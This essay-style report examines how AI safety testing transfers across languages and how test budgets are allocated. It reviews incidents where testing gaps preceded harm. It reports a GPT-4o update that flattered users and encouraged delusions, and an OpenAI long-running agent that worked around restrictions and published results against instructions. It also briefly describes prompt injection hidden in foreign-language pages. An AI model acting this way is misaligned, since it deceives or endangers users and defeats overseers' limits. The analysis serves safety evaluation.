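How far safety transfers between languages probably depends on whether a model recognises harm through one shared mechanism or a separate one for each language. Repairing a shared mechanism could help in every language, while a developer may have to repair separate ones one by one. Two 2026 papers on the internals of small open models seem to disagree about which is the case.

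Both used the same basic technique. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and they can score any prompt by how far its activations lie along it.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85, even where the models rarely refused.

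However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 7. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Amharic, harmful prompts score about 6 and harmless ones about 1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses neither. When Aziz and colleagues added more of the direction to the activations, the models refused many more of the low-resource prompts. This supports the view that the models had detected the harm but that this had not triggered a refusal.

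*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers computed one direction from English prompts and another from prompts in each African language. In nearly every case, the African-language direction retained less than 10% of the English one. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. Adapting the prompts to local culture made little difference to the direction. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and note that some models split Amharic words into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted.

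Both papers can be right because they report different measurements. Oppong and colleagues compared the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in other languages with the gap in English. Aziz and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two groups. For example, if the average scores are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, Hausa retains 10% of the signal. But if scores within each Hausa group have a standard deviation of 0.5, a random harmful prompt will still outscore a random harmless one about 92% of the time. The model has the information, but the signal may be too weak to trigger a refusal.

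Some figures still conflict. For Swahili in a Qwen2.5 model, Oppong and colleagues found a retained share slightly below zero, so harmful prompts scored a little lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found clear separation in every low-resource language they tested, including Swahili in a model from the same family. Aziz and colleagues used different prompts, took their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, and chose the layer where removing that direction reduced refusals most. These differences may explain the conflict, but nobody has run both measurements on the same prompts and layers.

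*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) suggests that transfer is a matter of degree. Ivanova tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in English and three languages of the former Soviet Union. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and far more in the other languages. Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the model's activations.

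| Language | Harmful requests the model complied with | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The English direction almost completely repaired Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, but only partly repaired Bashkir and Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped more in those two languages. Failure to act on recognised harm may therefore explain most of the problem in languages a model has learned fairly well, while weak recognition adds to it in languages it has barely learned.

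The model's design matters too. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal works similarly across languages in some model designs but not in others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that one multilingual model detected harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages, but produced refusals in a separate, later step.

Aziz and colleagues also measured transfer between low-resource languages. They calibrated a harm classifier with examples from one such language and tested it on the others. Their score combines missed harmful prompts with false alarms, and 1 is perfect. In Gemma, the classifier scored 0.912 in the language it was calibrated on and 0.908 in the others. In Qwen the scores were 0.843 and 0.792, and in Llama 0.804 and 0.628. A developer with a model like Gemma could fix harm detection in several languages using examples from one,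 but would have to measure transfer in its own model first.

Apart from the two papers on model design, all of this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far more capable, and outsiders can't examine their activations.

### Adaptive testing

An evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance how far to trust predictions between cells. Adaptive testing uses early results to choose where to test next:

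1. Run the same small number of pilot tests in every cell.
2. Estimate each cell's failure rate from its own results and those of similar cells.
3. Run more tests where the estimated failure rate is high or very uncertain.
4. Keep some tests in reserve for cells that look safe.

The evaluator then updates the estimates and repeats the last three steps until the budget runs out.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, used a two-stage version to measure how often models answer questions in mathematics, science and programming correctly. Each question played the part of a cell. Their method of estimation "borrows strength", which means that it pulls each cell's result towards the average for the group. In a simplified form, a cell with *f* failures in *m* pilot tests gets the estimate

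(*f* + κ*a*)/(*m* + κ),

where *a* is the average failure rate in the group and κ is the number of tests that the average is worth. If *a* is 10% and κ is 20, a cell with no failures in ten tests gets an estimate of 6.7% instead of zero. A cell with four failures gets 20% instead of 40%. The data determine κ, which is large when the cells in a group have similar results and small when they differ.

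Borrowing works best among similar cells. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, and the clustering of failures by language family also supports grouping languages that way. But borrowing is less accurate for a cell that differs from the rest of its group. If the cell with four failures in ten tests does fail 40% of the time, borrowing understates its failure rate by half until more tests are run.

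After the pilot, Shen and colleagues divided the remaining tests by Neyman allocation, with at least one new test for every question. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance of the overall score by an average of 12.8% to 33.6% compared with equal division, with larger reductions at larger budgets. Allocating the tests with perfect knowledge of each question's variability would have reduced it by about 60%.

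The gains can be much larger when the goal is to find failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI agent that handled airline bookings in 70 scenarios. They scored the impact of a failure from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action the agent could not undo. At each step, their method drew a plausible failure rate for every scenario, multiplied it by the impact score and tested the scenario with the highest result. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight would have found, compared with 25% for dividing the trials equally among the scenarios. With 700 trials, the figures were almost 100% and 81%.

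Those percentages count every failed trial, so a method can do well by rerunning the same broken scenario. A red team looking for new problems would gain less. The method also used only 2.8% of its 50 trials on scenarios that never failed in the recordings, compared with 34% for equal division. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count such trials as waste, but an evaluator who must show that a cell is safe needs them.

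### When a clean pilot starves a dangerous cell

When a cell passes every test, as in the earlier example of a ten-test English pilot, the failure rate and standard deviation estimated from its raw results are both zero. A plan that allocates tests by either estimate will therefore stop testing that cell.

Suppose 600 of the 6,000 cells in the larger grid have a failure rate of 10% and the rest have a failure rate of 1%. Each of the 600 has a 35% chance of passing all ten pilot tests (0.9¹⁰), so about 209 of them would show no failures and receive no further tests. Later rounds would correct the estimate for a cell that looked worse than it is by bad luck, because that cell would receive more tests, but they wouldn't correct the estimates for these 209.

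A cell that fails all its pilot tests has an estimated standard deviation of zero, just like a cell that passes them all. Neyman allocation from raw results would therefore assign no more tests to the cells that appear most dangerous.

Shen and colleagues tested a version that used raw pilot results. Even with settings chosen in hindsight, it reduced the variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, because questions whose pilot answers were all right or all wrong usually received only one compulsory extra test. Borrowing strength from similar cells keeps the estimate above zero, so a cell with no failures so far can still receive more tests, particularly if tests in similar cells have failed.

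Keeping some tests in reserve offers further protection. If every cell with a clean pilot received another 19 tests, the number of dangerous cells that still showed no failures would fall from about 209 to 28. This would take nearly 97,000 tests, more than the 60,000 in the pilot, and most would go to cells that really are safer. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that too much exploration of groups that look stable wastes the budget. Rechecking only a random sample of clean cells, plus those whose related cells did badly, would take fewer tests.

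Some cells belong in the reserve because the model may have passed without understanding the question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their average rate of harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, but the models refused no more often in those languages. When the researchers excluded copyright requests and compared only requests the models had understood, the harm rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. An evaluator should therefore retest such cells whenever an update improves the model's grasp of the language.

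Adaptive testing can also do slightly worse than equal division. This happened in one of Shen and colleagues' cases, where the variance rose by up to 2.4%. The model got almost all of the 100 questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and the pilot was too short to show which ones varied most. Safety tests often look like this because most cells have failure rates near zero, so evaluators shouldn't expect the average gains from academic questions to carry over.

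### Old results and live feedback

Developers usually have results from earlier models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) examined how useful such results are when testers have a fixed collection of known attacks and can make only a few attempts per harmful request. Ranking attacks by past success rate gave testers a strong start. But when the researchers added new defences to the model, the old ranking became much less reliable, and some high-ranked attacks dropped well down the list.

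Updating the ranking after each request partly corrected this. Live feedback helped most where past results were outdated, and it made up for some of the loss when there were no past results. The outcome also depended on the order of the requests, because early successes and failures influenced what the testers tried later.

The study ranked attacks rather than languages or media, but a plan for testing cells could go wrong in the same way. The evaluator can use an earlier version's failure rate as *a* in the formula for borrowing strength, and reduce κ whenever the developer changes the safeguards. With κ = 200, an old failure rate of 1% and four failures in ten new tests give an estimate of 2.9%. With κ = 10, the same results give 20.5%, which moves the cell towards the front of the queue.

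## Incidents that followed from gaps in testing

An adaptive plan can move tests only among the cells on the evaluator's list. In several incidents since 2025, an AI system failed in a kind of conversation or task that its developer's test list seems to have left out. These incidents are some evidence of whether gaps in testing matter outside the laboratory.

Three questions help to separate a gap in testing from other causes:

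- Was the cell untested?
- Was the risk known beforehand?
- Would testing probably have prevented the harm?

The remedy depends on whether anyone knew about the problem beforehand. If a restaurant poisons its customers because nobody checked the fridge, it needs inspections. If the manager saw that the fridge was warm and opened anyway, more inspections won't help, and the restaurant needs a rule about when to close.

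### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval by agreeing with them and flattering them. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and told another user that they were a divine messenger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after the rollout finished, then restored the previous version.

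OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before launch. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Specialists tried the model by hand, and a small group of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. Most of the results looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

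OpenAI knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models prohibited sycophantic behavior. Georgetown Law also points to two public sets of test questions about sycophancy.

A dedicated test would probably have detected the problem. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the model that replaced it. In early trials with real users, the new model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

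A bad score on a sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. Some of the expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it. At the time, the company used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and poor results didn't usually block a release. It might have treated a sycophancy test the same way. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

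The A/B test also shows how an average over all users can hide dangerous responses to a small group. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 7 people in the first group and 15 in the second. Even if the model answered all of them dangerously, the average rating would barely change. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, so the same percentages would amount to 350,000 and 750,000 people.

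OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company evaluated the combined model before release, but without a sycophancy test it had little chance of noticing this interaction.

The harm from the update itself is hard to establish. Georgetown Law describes people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged, including a man who died after charging at police officers with a knife, but doesn't link those cases to the four days in April.

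### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. The same day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

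*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts. The plaintiffs infer this from the *GPT-5 System Card*, which presents an older set of standard tests alongside a newer set that uses multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for both kinds of test. The figures below are the percentages of responses about self-harm that a judge model did not rate as unsafe.

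| Model | Older standard test | Newer test, users expressing intent | Newer test, requests for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o had a perfect score on the older test and looked slightly safer than the two gpt-oss models, but it was the least safe of the four models in both categories on the newer test. A developer with only the older results would have ranked the models in the wrong order for difficult conversations.

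The drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because OpenAI deliberately made the newer conversations harder. A cleaner experiment would compare responses to the same request at the start of a conversation and after a hundred messages. OpenAI may have run tests with longer conversations that it didn't publish, but on the public evidence, long conversations about self-harm had received much less testing than single requests.

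It is unclear when the company learned of the weakness. It wrote in August 2025 that it had learned "over time", which could mean before or after the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The complaint alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports a further allegation that he moved up the launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

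Later tests led to repairs. In October 2025, OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

| Area | August version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The percentages are the share of responses that fully complied with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests but was only then adding the other two areas, where the August version did far worse. This fits the idea that developers fix what they measure, but the comparison is only suggestive because the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty.

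The company also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. Harder tests then found more problems to fix. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI began to simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes another update that improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also deals with risks that emerge across separate conversations, such as when someone reveals distress in one chat and makes an ordinary-looking request in the next. An evaluator who tested only single conversations, however long, would miss these risks.

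Better testing before launch might have reduced the danger to Adam Raine, but OpenAI seems to have had warnings during his chats. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, while the conversations continued. The complaint also alleges that the last photograph he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of related messages. If these claims are accurate, the company also needed to respond better to its warnings and interpret pictures in light of earlier messages.

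OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In February, a judge grouped 12 wrongful death cases against the company (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These cases could reveal internal records of what OpenAI tested and when.

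### Agents that worked for hours

In OpenAI's next case, the gap in testing concerned the length of tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Once, it published results outside the company despite an instruction to share them only internally.

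Many existing safety checks applied to individual actions. They blocked forbidden actions and required approval for sensitive ones, but a series of steps that each looked acceptable could still lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large cash deposit into many small ones, each below the reporting limit.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others. A test with five actions then has a 0.5% chance of including a failure, so an evaluator would need about 200 such tests to see one. A task with 500 actions has a 39% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A persistent model could fail more often than this, because each obstacle may lead it to try something riskier.

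OpenAI says its tests before deployment had not captured these failures. It is less clear whether the company had foreseen them, though the general danger that harmless steps could combine into a harmful sequence was not new. Longer safety tests would probably have revealed the behaviour, since one of the incidents happened while the company was evaluating the model's ability on a long research task.

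OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Replaying old incidents shows that a repair works on known problems, but it is weaker evidence that the repair will work on new ones. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

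OpenAI reported no serious harm from these incidents, largely because few people had access to the model and staff were watching it. The limited release served as a further stage of testing, which ChatGPT's users did not benefit from in April 2025.

### Photographs of real people

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs. Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) reports that Grok had produced undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Grok posted a statement attributing this to lapses in its safeguards, but a chatbot's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence of the cause.

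It is still unclear how much testing X and xAI had done, but regulators are investigating X's risk assessments, which should identify what a red team needs to try. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. X had to send the Commission a risk assessment before deployment, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) explains that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

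The Commission has already said that the risks "seem to have materialised", in a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). Ofcom's inquiry was still open in October, when the regulator published *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

The danger was easy to foresee. Apps that generate fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs had existed for years, and Ofcom notes that sharing intimate images without consent is illegal in the UK. Testing would probably have found the weakness. Even if only one request in ten had succeeded, a few dozen attempts would very probably have revealed it. But this would have prevented harm only if the companies had then delayed or restricted the feature.

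Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, quotes a defence of Grok that attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of its prompts. It also cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on 15 January, after X had announced restrictions. The restrictions reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok Assistant on the same site. The product through which people use a model is therefore another feature to include in the list of cells, because a fix in one product may not carry over to another.

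### Harm in neglected languages

The best-documented harms in languages that a technology company had neglected occurred on social media, before today's chatbots. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, fled a campaign of violence by Myanmar's army. Facebook users had been spreading hatred of them for years, much of it in Burmese. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. That November, after commissioning an independent assessment, the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

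Activists had warned Facebook of the risk well before 2017. Checking a sample of Burmese posts would have shown how much incitement Facebook's reviewers and software were missing. Better moderation could have removed some of it, although nobody can say how much violence that would have prevented in a campaign led by an army.

Facebook later drew similar complaints over Ethiopia, where a civil war began in 2020. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told British MPs in 2021 that the company's safety systems supported only two of the country's languages. In a lawsuit filed in Kenya in 2022, Abrham Meareg alleges that Facebook posts led to the murder of his father, a chemistry professor, and that the company failed to remove the posts in time even though Abrham had reported them. If this is true, testing in more languages would not have been enough, because Facebook also needed reviewers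 to act on reports.

No comparably well-documented incident from 2025 or 2026 shows a chatbot causing harm because its developer had failed to test it in a particular language. The attacker who stole data from Mexican agencies wrote prompts in Spanish, but there is no evidence that the same requests would have failed in English. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers an October 2026 lawsuit by the parents of a Chinese woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Her nationality doesn't establish which language she used, so the case isn't evidence of a language gap.

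### A weakness found by an audit

Audits have found such gaps without identifying anyone who was harmed. One is *Lost in Translation* (2026), by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In March 2026, ADL researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, in English and Persian. ADL reported in July that all four were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

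One prompt asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers consistently called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed military strategy and national interests. The Persian word is a common insult, and the researchers suggest that models learn to reproduce it because Persian text seldom explains what is wrong with it.

Other differences were unrelated to word usage. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian answers. Several chatbots treated the war as hypothetical when answering in Persian, although it had already begun.

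The audit is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. The researchers compared the answers by close reading and did not calculate failure rates. They read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 translations. ADL reports 800 responses, but the method it describes (eight prompts, four chatbots, two languages and ten repetitions) would produce 640. Some prompts contained insults that are well known in Iran but less familiar in the United States, so the results don't show how the chatbots handle typical Persian questions.

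An audit like this tests whether a model can fail. An incident also requires that someone received a bad answer, relied on it or was its target, and was harmed as a result. A Persian answer about the war may already have misled someone, but the audit didn't include a search for such cases.

### Rare languages or untested behaviours?

| Case | What testing or monitoring missed | Was the cell untested? | Was the risk known? | Would testing probably have prevented the harm? |
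|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | A behaviour | Yes, no dedicated test | Yes | Yes, if a bad score could block the launch |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | Long conversations | Largely, judging by published tests | Unclear when OpenAI learned of it | Possibly, but OpenAI denies causing the death |
| OpenAI's long-running agent | Sequences of actions | Yes | In general terms | Probably, and limited access kept the harm small |
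| Grok's image editing | A medium and a use | Unknown, under investigation | Yes | Probably, if the companies had acted on it |
| Facebook in Myanmar | A language | Barely monitored | Yes | In part |
| Facebook in Ethiopia | Several languages | Little support in most languages | Yes, after Myanmar | In part |

The documented harms from chatbots came mainly from untested behaviours, conversation lengths and uses. None of the four AI cases depended on a rare language. ChatGPT failed despite being one of the most heavily tested products in the world, and Adam Raine wrote in English.

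These failures still belong to the long tail. Conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning involve about one user in 700 each week, which makes them rarer than conversations in many languages. If a test plan divided English text only by subject, they would fall inside its largest cells and be easy to miss. Splitting each of the grid's 6,000 cells into single requests, long conversations and risks spread over several chats would produce 18,000 cells. At 300 tests per cell, full coverage would take 5.4 million tests, and long conversations take far more time to test than single requests. Evaluators might therefore do better to add conversation length only for subjects where it could make an answer dangerous, such as mental health.

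The Facebook cases are a reason not to dismiss languages when choosing what to test. Even if Facebook was responsible for only a small part of the violence in Myanmar, that violence was far larger in scale than any documented harm from a chatbot. But neglecting a language might do less damage in a chatbot, because most chatbot conversations reach one person, while posts on a social network can incite a crowd.

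### What incident records leave out

Six cases are too few to estimate how often each kind of gap causes harm, and harm in languages with few speakers is less likely to become public. For that to happen, a family needs to find the conversation, connect it with what happened, and reach a lawyer, regulator or journalist who can read it. Most of the cases against OpenAI described here are in American courts.

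Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 serious harms in English, of which 10% become public, and 50 in Yoruba, of which 1% do. The public record would contain about 100 English cases and, on average, half a Yoruba case. The chatbot would appear to cause 200 times as many serious harms in English as in Yoruba, when the true ratio is 20. There would be a 60% chance of no public Yoruba case (0.99⁵⁰), so the lack of a known incident in a small language is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe in that language. There may also be fewer harms in Yoruba because the chatbot works too badly in it for many people to use.

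Hindsight also distorts how people judge warnings. After an incident, they look for warnings and usually find some, but they rarely count similar ones that came to nothing. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the April update. To judge how much weight the company should have given this, an outsider would need to know how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well.

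Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers express doubts about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Of 100 updates, they would flag 9 bad ones and 27 good ones, so three-quarters of the flagged updates would be fine. A developer might still delay all 36, because a few more days of testing would do little harm compared with a dangerous release. But launching after a warning would look less reckless to someone who knew about the false alarms than to someone who saw only the one failure.

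OpenAI's rule against sycophancy and the public test sets already existed in April 2025, so the judgement that the risk was known doesn't rely on hindsight. The evidence on long conversations is weaker, because OpenAI's public statement came after the death. Georgetown Law says outsiders still need to see internal messages, test results and the approval process for the April update, among other things.

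Even a complete and accurate record of incidents would not be enough to show that testing works. If 80% of conversations fell in untested cells and testing made no difference, about 80% of incidents would come from those cells. If 90% of incidents came from them instead, the risk per conversation would be 2.25 times as high in untested cells as in tested ones, since (90/10) ÷ (80/20) = 2.25. That ratio could still understate the value of testing, because developers tend to test the subjects they consider most dangerous.

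The public rarely hears about faults that testing catches before release. A model might have 100 dangerous faults in English and 5 in Swahili. If testers fix 95 of the English faults but never test in Swahili, five remain in each language, and someone who looked only at later incidents might conclude that testing in English had achieved nothing. If the developer then stopped testing in English, the next version could be released with 100 faults in that language. OpenAI's report on its long-running agent is unusual because it describes failures that the company caught while few people had access. If developers regularly published the faults they found before release, with the language, medium and length of each conversation, evaluators could count the harms that testing prevents.

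## Combining the three weights in one test plan

A developer has to divide its tests before it knows which gaps will lead to harm. The three weights, by users, by attackers and by severity, favour different cells, and each test in one cell leaves one fewer for the others.

### Five ways to divide a thousand tests

The five-cell example shows the trade-offs between the choices. As in the minimax calculation, each test leads to a repair that removes about 0.5% of the failures remaining in its cell. The average failure rate in the table weights each cell by its share of use. The worst rate is the highest in any cell, which matters most if an attacker can choose which cell to target.

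| Plan | English text | Hindi text | Swahili text | Spoken Egyptian Arabic | Yoruba with images | Average rate | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.85% | 20% |
| In proportion to use | 700 | 200 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0.78% | 19.5% |
| Lowest average | 355 | 243 | 186 | 216 | 0 | 0.57% | 20% |
| Minimax | 0 | 9 | 192 | 330 | 469 | 1.27% | 1.9% |
| Halfway between lowest average and minimax | 178 | 126 | 189 | 273 | 234 | 0.74% | 6.2% |
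| Lowest average with a 5% ceiling | 286 | 174 | 116 | 147 | 277 | 0.70% | 5.0% |

Testing in proportion to use is not the best plan even for the average user, because it runs too many tests on English text. English text starts with 700 failures per 100,000 conversations, and 700 tests reduce them to 21, but the last 350 tests prevent only about 100 failures. The plan with the lowest average failure rate runs each test where it will prevent the most failures. This leaves about 119 failures per 100,000 conversations in each of the four larger cells. The plan never tests Yoruba with images, which starts with only 100.

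Minimax reduces the worst rate to 1.9%, but its average is more than twice the lowest possible. The halfway plan averages the two allocations and does better than proportional testing on both measures. The first tests in a cell help most, so a plan that runs some tests in every cell keeps much of the benefit of each extreme.

A developer can do better still by capping the rate in every cell and then using the remaining tests to lower the average. With a cap of 5%, both the average and the worst rate are lower than in the halfway plan. Raising the cap to 10% would lower the average to 0.61%. Someone still has to choose the cap, but the choice is explicit, so other people can dispute it.

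The table treats all failures as equally harmful. To include severity, the developer multiplies each cell's share of use by the harm from one failure. If a failure on Yoruba inputs with images did ten times as much harm as a failure elsewhere, the plan with the least expected harm would give that cell 341 tests instead of none.

Since severity depends mostly on the subject, a developer could first split the budget between severe and common harms, then divide each part among languages and media. For severe misuse, an attacker picks the cell, so the developer should accept a higher average failure rate to keep the highest rate in any cell low. For common harms, the developer can allocate tests mostly by share of use, with a looser limit on the highest failure rate to protect small groups.

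### When the assumptions fail

All the figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the developer knows the failure rates, repairs are equally fast in every cell, and a repair in one cell does not affect the others.

A developer who doesn't know the failure rates has to use part of the budget to estimate them. Proportional testing avoids this because it needs only usage figures. Estimation errors are most dangerous under minimax, which gives almost no tests to a cell that wrongly looks safe. Adaptive testing can correct some of these errors as results come in.

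If repairs are slower in rare cells, minimax moves tests towards those cells, while the lowest-average plan would move tests away from them because each test there achieves less. The two plans would then differ more, and any given ceiling would harm the average user more.

Transfer has the opposite effect. If repairs in English also worked in Yoruba, proportional testing would lower the worst rate far more than the table shows. Minimax testing would also help English speakers if repairs in Yoruba worked in English. If every repair worked equally well in every cell, all five plans would give the same result, and the developer could test wherever it was cheapest.

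### Three tiers of languages

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, suggested a rougher way to combine the weights. Its brief, which covers only CBRN and advanced cyber risks, proposed the three tiers described earlier, from full tests down to a minimum level of safety. It also proposed using more languages for jailbreak tests.

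The brief names several factors that should decide which languages to cover, and they correspond to different weights.

| Part of the proposal | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Number of speakers | People affected |
| Threat activity in a region | Where known attackers are |
| Chance that attackers exploit weak safeguards | Attackers who search for the weakest cell |
| Variety of language families and scripts | How well tests predict results in untested languages |
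| Minimum level of safety for low-resource languages | Fairness, and a limit on the worst cell |
| More languages in jailbreak tests | Attackers who can switch languages |
| Restriction to CBRN and cyber risks | Severity |

The list is sensible, but the brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or how to weigh the factors against one another, so two developers could follow it and test quite different languages. One criterion for the first tier is the availability of resources. Choosing languages with plenty of data and graders makes testing easier, but it also favours the languages that developers already test.

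The wider jailbreak tests matter because an attacker would look for failures in the languages tested least. Suppose a developer tests one severe subject, in text only, with 300 tests in each of 10 languages, 100 in each of 30 and 30 in each of 60. This takes 7,800 tests, compared with 30,000 for 300 tests in each of the 100 languages. By the rule of three, finding no failures would rule out failure rates above about 1%, 3% and 10% in the three tiers. Increasing the jailbreak tests in the third tier to 100 per language would take another 4,200 tests and lower the bound there from about 10% to 3%.

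The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product. If a harmful answer in Thai gets through, the fault may be in the model's training or in a filter the developer added later, and the two need different fixes.

Another of its concerns is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. An agent working for an English speaker may open a page in Burmese, and filters designed for English may miss the instructions hidden there. Usage figures based on what people type would still count this as English use. A test plan for agents therefore needs to count the languages agents read as well as the languages their users write.

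### Promises and current practice

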